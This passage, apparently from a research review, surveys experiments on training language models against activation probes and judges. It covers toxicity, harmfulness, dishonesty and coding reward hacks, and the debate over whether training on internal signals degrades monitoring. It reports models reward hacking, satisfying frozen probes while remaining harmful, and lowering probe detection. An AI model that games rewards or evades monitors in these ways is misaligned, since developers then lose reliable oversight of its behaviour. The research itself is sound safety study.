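| Trained with the flaw, unmonitored | 11% |
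| Improved probe | 11% |
| Improved judge | 32% |

The probe reduced hacking by 9 points but did not improve accuracy. RLFR also used hallucination probes and got much better results, but it trained them on the policy's own claims and corrections. The judge also had an advantage, since it could use its knowledge of famous people to recognize invented facts.

All three environments have a known flaw and a way to label every hack. A 4-billion-parameter policy may be worse at adapting to a monitor than a larger one. No intervention in the study eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

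### Training against toxicity

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) examines whether probes still detect a behavior after a model is trained against them. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, reply to toxic internet comments. They labeled the replies with a text classifier and trained each probe on 500 of them.

In the more successful of their two methods, the original model writes five replies to each comment. A probe scores each reply for toxicity, and the researchers pair the lowest-scoring reply with the highest-scoring one. They then train the model to prefer the lower-scoring reply using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. For comparison, they also make pairs with the text classifier.

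After training, the researchers tested *held-out* probes, which had not been used during training, and *retrained* probes, fitted from scratch to the trained model's hidden states.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

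The single probe used for training also kept an AUROC of 0.977. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier harmed the probes more than training with the probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probes read because it learns to prefer replies by their probe scores.

A simpler explanation for why the probes still worked after training is that the model had little opportunity to learn to evade them. The probes scored only the original model's replies, once, before training began. Training therefore couldn't reinforce new ways of writing that raised the score, as reinforcement learning can. The evidence is also thin, because each method was run only once and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the gap between 11% and 15% is only four replies.

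Their other method fine-tunes the model to imitate toxic comments while adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = language-modeling loss + λp,

where p is the probe's estimate of toxicity and λ sets the strength. Here gradients do flow through the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%, a difference of three replies. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, and retrained probes reached 0.973. Detection survived, but the penalty had barely changed the model's behavior.

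Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike. That would leave the AUROC almost unchanged, but a monitor with the old threshold would miss more toxic replies.

### Refitting the probe during training

In a stronger test, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, trains models against probes for harmful answers and for dishonesty. It lets gradients flow through the probe and measures larger changes in behavior. The models include two with 7 to 8 billion parameters that readily comply with harmful requests and, for the honesty tests, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

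With frozen probes, the models soon satisfied the probe but remained harmful. The researchers then updated the probe after every training step by running its original labeled examples through the current model. With this change, harmfulness fell substantially and honesty under pressure improved, while the selected models kept at least 95% of their general ability. The models rarely refused harmful requests outright and often treated them as harmless questions, which is safer but not what a developer would normally intend.

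Probes trained from scratch on the finished models detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models. Fel and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model not to let sycophancy influence its preferences between answers. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe separated the cases perfectly throughout training. In their reward-hacking experiments, refitting also restored detection after training with gradients through the probe had weakened the original detector.

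In their test on harmful requests, reading the reward from a frozen copy also damaged monitoring less than using continuously updated probes did, and the resulting models were less harmful at the same level of general ability. Frozen probes may therefore fail mainly when gradients can change the hidden states the probe reads.

Refitting a probe requires labeled examples from the trained model, which are not always available. A text classifier can label toxic replies, and a test suite can identify many coding hacks. But if a model has learned to deceive in a way that no other check detects, nobody can label the examples a new probe would need.

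### The dispute over training on internal signals

This limit is central to a long-running argument about whether developers should train on internal signals. Critics want to keep these signals for testing, because a signal used in training no longer provides independent evidence about the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or the tools that examine that process.

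*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post from February 2026, applies this objection to Goodfire, the company behind RLFR. Anthropic's monitoring of its training records is mostly consistent with the critics' rule, because the probes' scores never enter the reward.

The run in which recall fell from 89% to 48% without a single hack is close to what the critics predict. But the retrained probes are evidence against the strongest version of their claim, that training on a signal destroys the ability to detect the behavior. They showed that in these experiments the information usually remained in the hidden states, even though the old probe detected it less well. This doesn't help much if a developer has only the old probe and doesn't know that it has become less reliable.

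Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that the concern about the held-out test is real and proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training requires tools that need little compute and can run constantly, while a test before release can use slow, thorough ones. The essay calls this solution hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. It also acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store information, which limits how independent the tools can be of each other.

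The evidence is mixed on whether a held-out monitor stays accurate when another is used in training. In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell 43 points during training. Three other judges that played no part in the training lost between 30 and 34 points on the same responses. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might hold up, but a second language model reading the same text was not an independent test here. Probes on distant layers fared better, since their scores hardly drifted or even rose, but that measurement covers only changes in the hidden states, not in the text. A developer who relies on a held-out tool would have to measure how much it degrades along with the one used in training.

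Nanda, who co-wrote the monitor study and works at Google DeepMind, argues that only research can show whether the practice helps. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow measures of outputs but forbid internal ones. Some goals may even be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model acted well only because it believed someone was watching. Nanda thinks leading developers are unlikely to adopt the technique soon, because it would complicate their training systems.

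There is now some evidence about several of Nanda's predictions. Nanda expected that researchers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and the toxicity study weakly supports this. Nanda was more worried that refitting a probe throughout training might produce models that no probe can read easily. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers refitted a probe throughout training, and new probes still worked. Nanda also expected that an intervention doesn't need to be as robust when the model can easily learn an acceptable alternative. The lower hacking rate on easier coding problems and the success of RLFR both fit this prediction.

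Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, takes a narrower position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes agrees with the critics that straightforwardly training language models on internal signals is almost certainly a bad idea, but thinks a different design might avoid the main problem. Byrnes uses human compassion as an example. People feel distress when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to internal beliefs.

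In Byrnes's account, the brain uses rewards to update desires and prediction errors to update beliefs, so a reward based on beliefs creates no direct pressure to distort them. Current language models lack this separation, and Byrnes offers no experiment with a system that has it. Reading the probe from a frozen copy of the model, as in RLFR, provides part of the same protection.

In a later footnote, Byrnes adds that even the separated design could reinforce a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the alarm. Something similar happened in the Countdown runs, and screening has the same weakness.

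Others in the debate think the danger depends on how superficial the probe's features are. A policy can change a superficial feature, such as the careful-sounding style in the Countdown runs, without giving up the bad behavior or harming its abilities, so training will probably change it. If the features are essential to the behavior, the policy can't lower its probe score without changing what it does.

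Fel and colleagues tested the choice of features more directly in an image experiment. They trained a classifier on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and added a penalty for relying on the background. Accuracy on the hardest group of test images was about 80% when they defined "background" by the weights of a logistic probe, and about 90% when they used the difference between the average hidden states for the two backgrounds. The best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for training against it, so a developer can't tell from a probe's AUROC whether its score is safe to use as a penalty.
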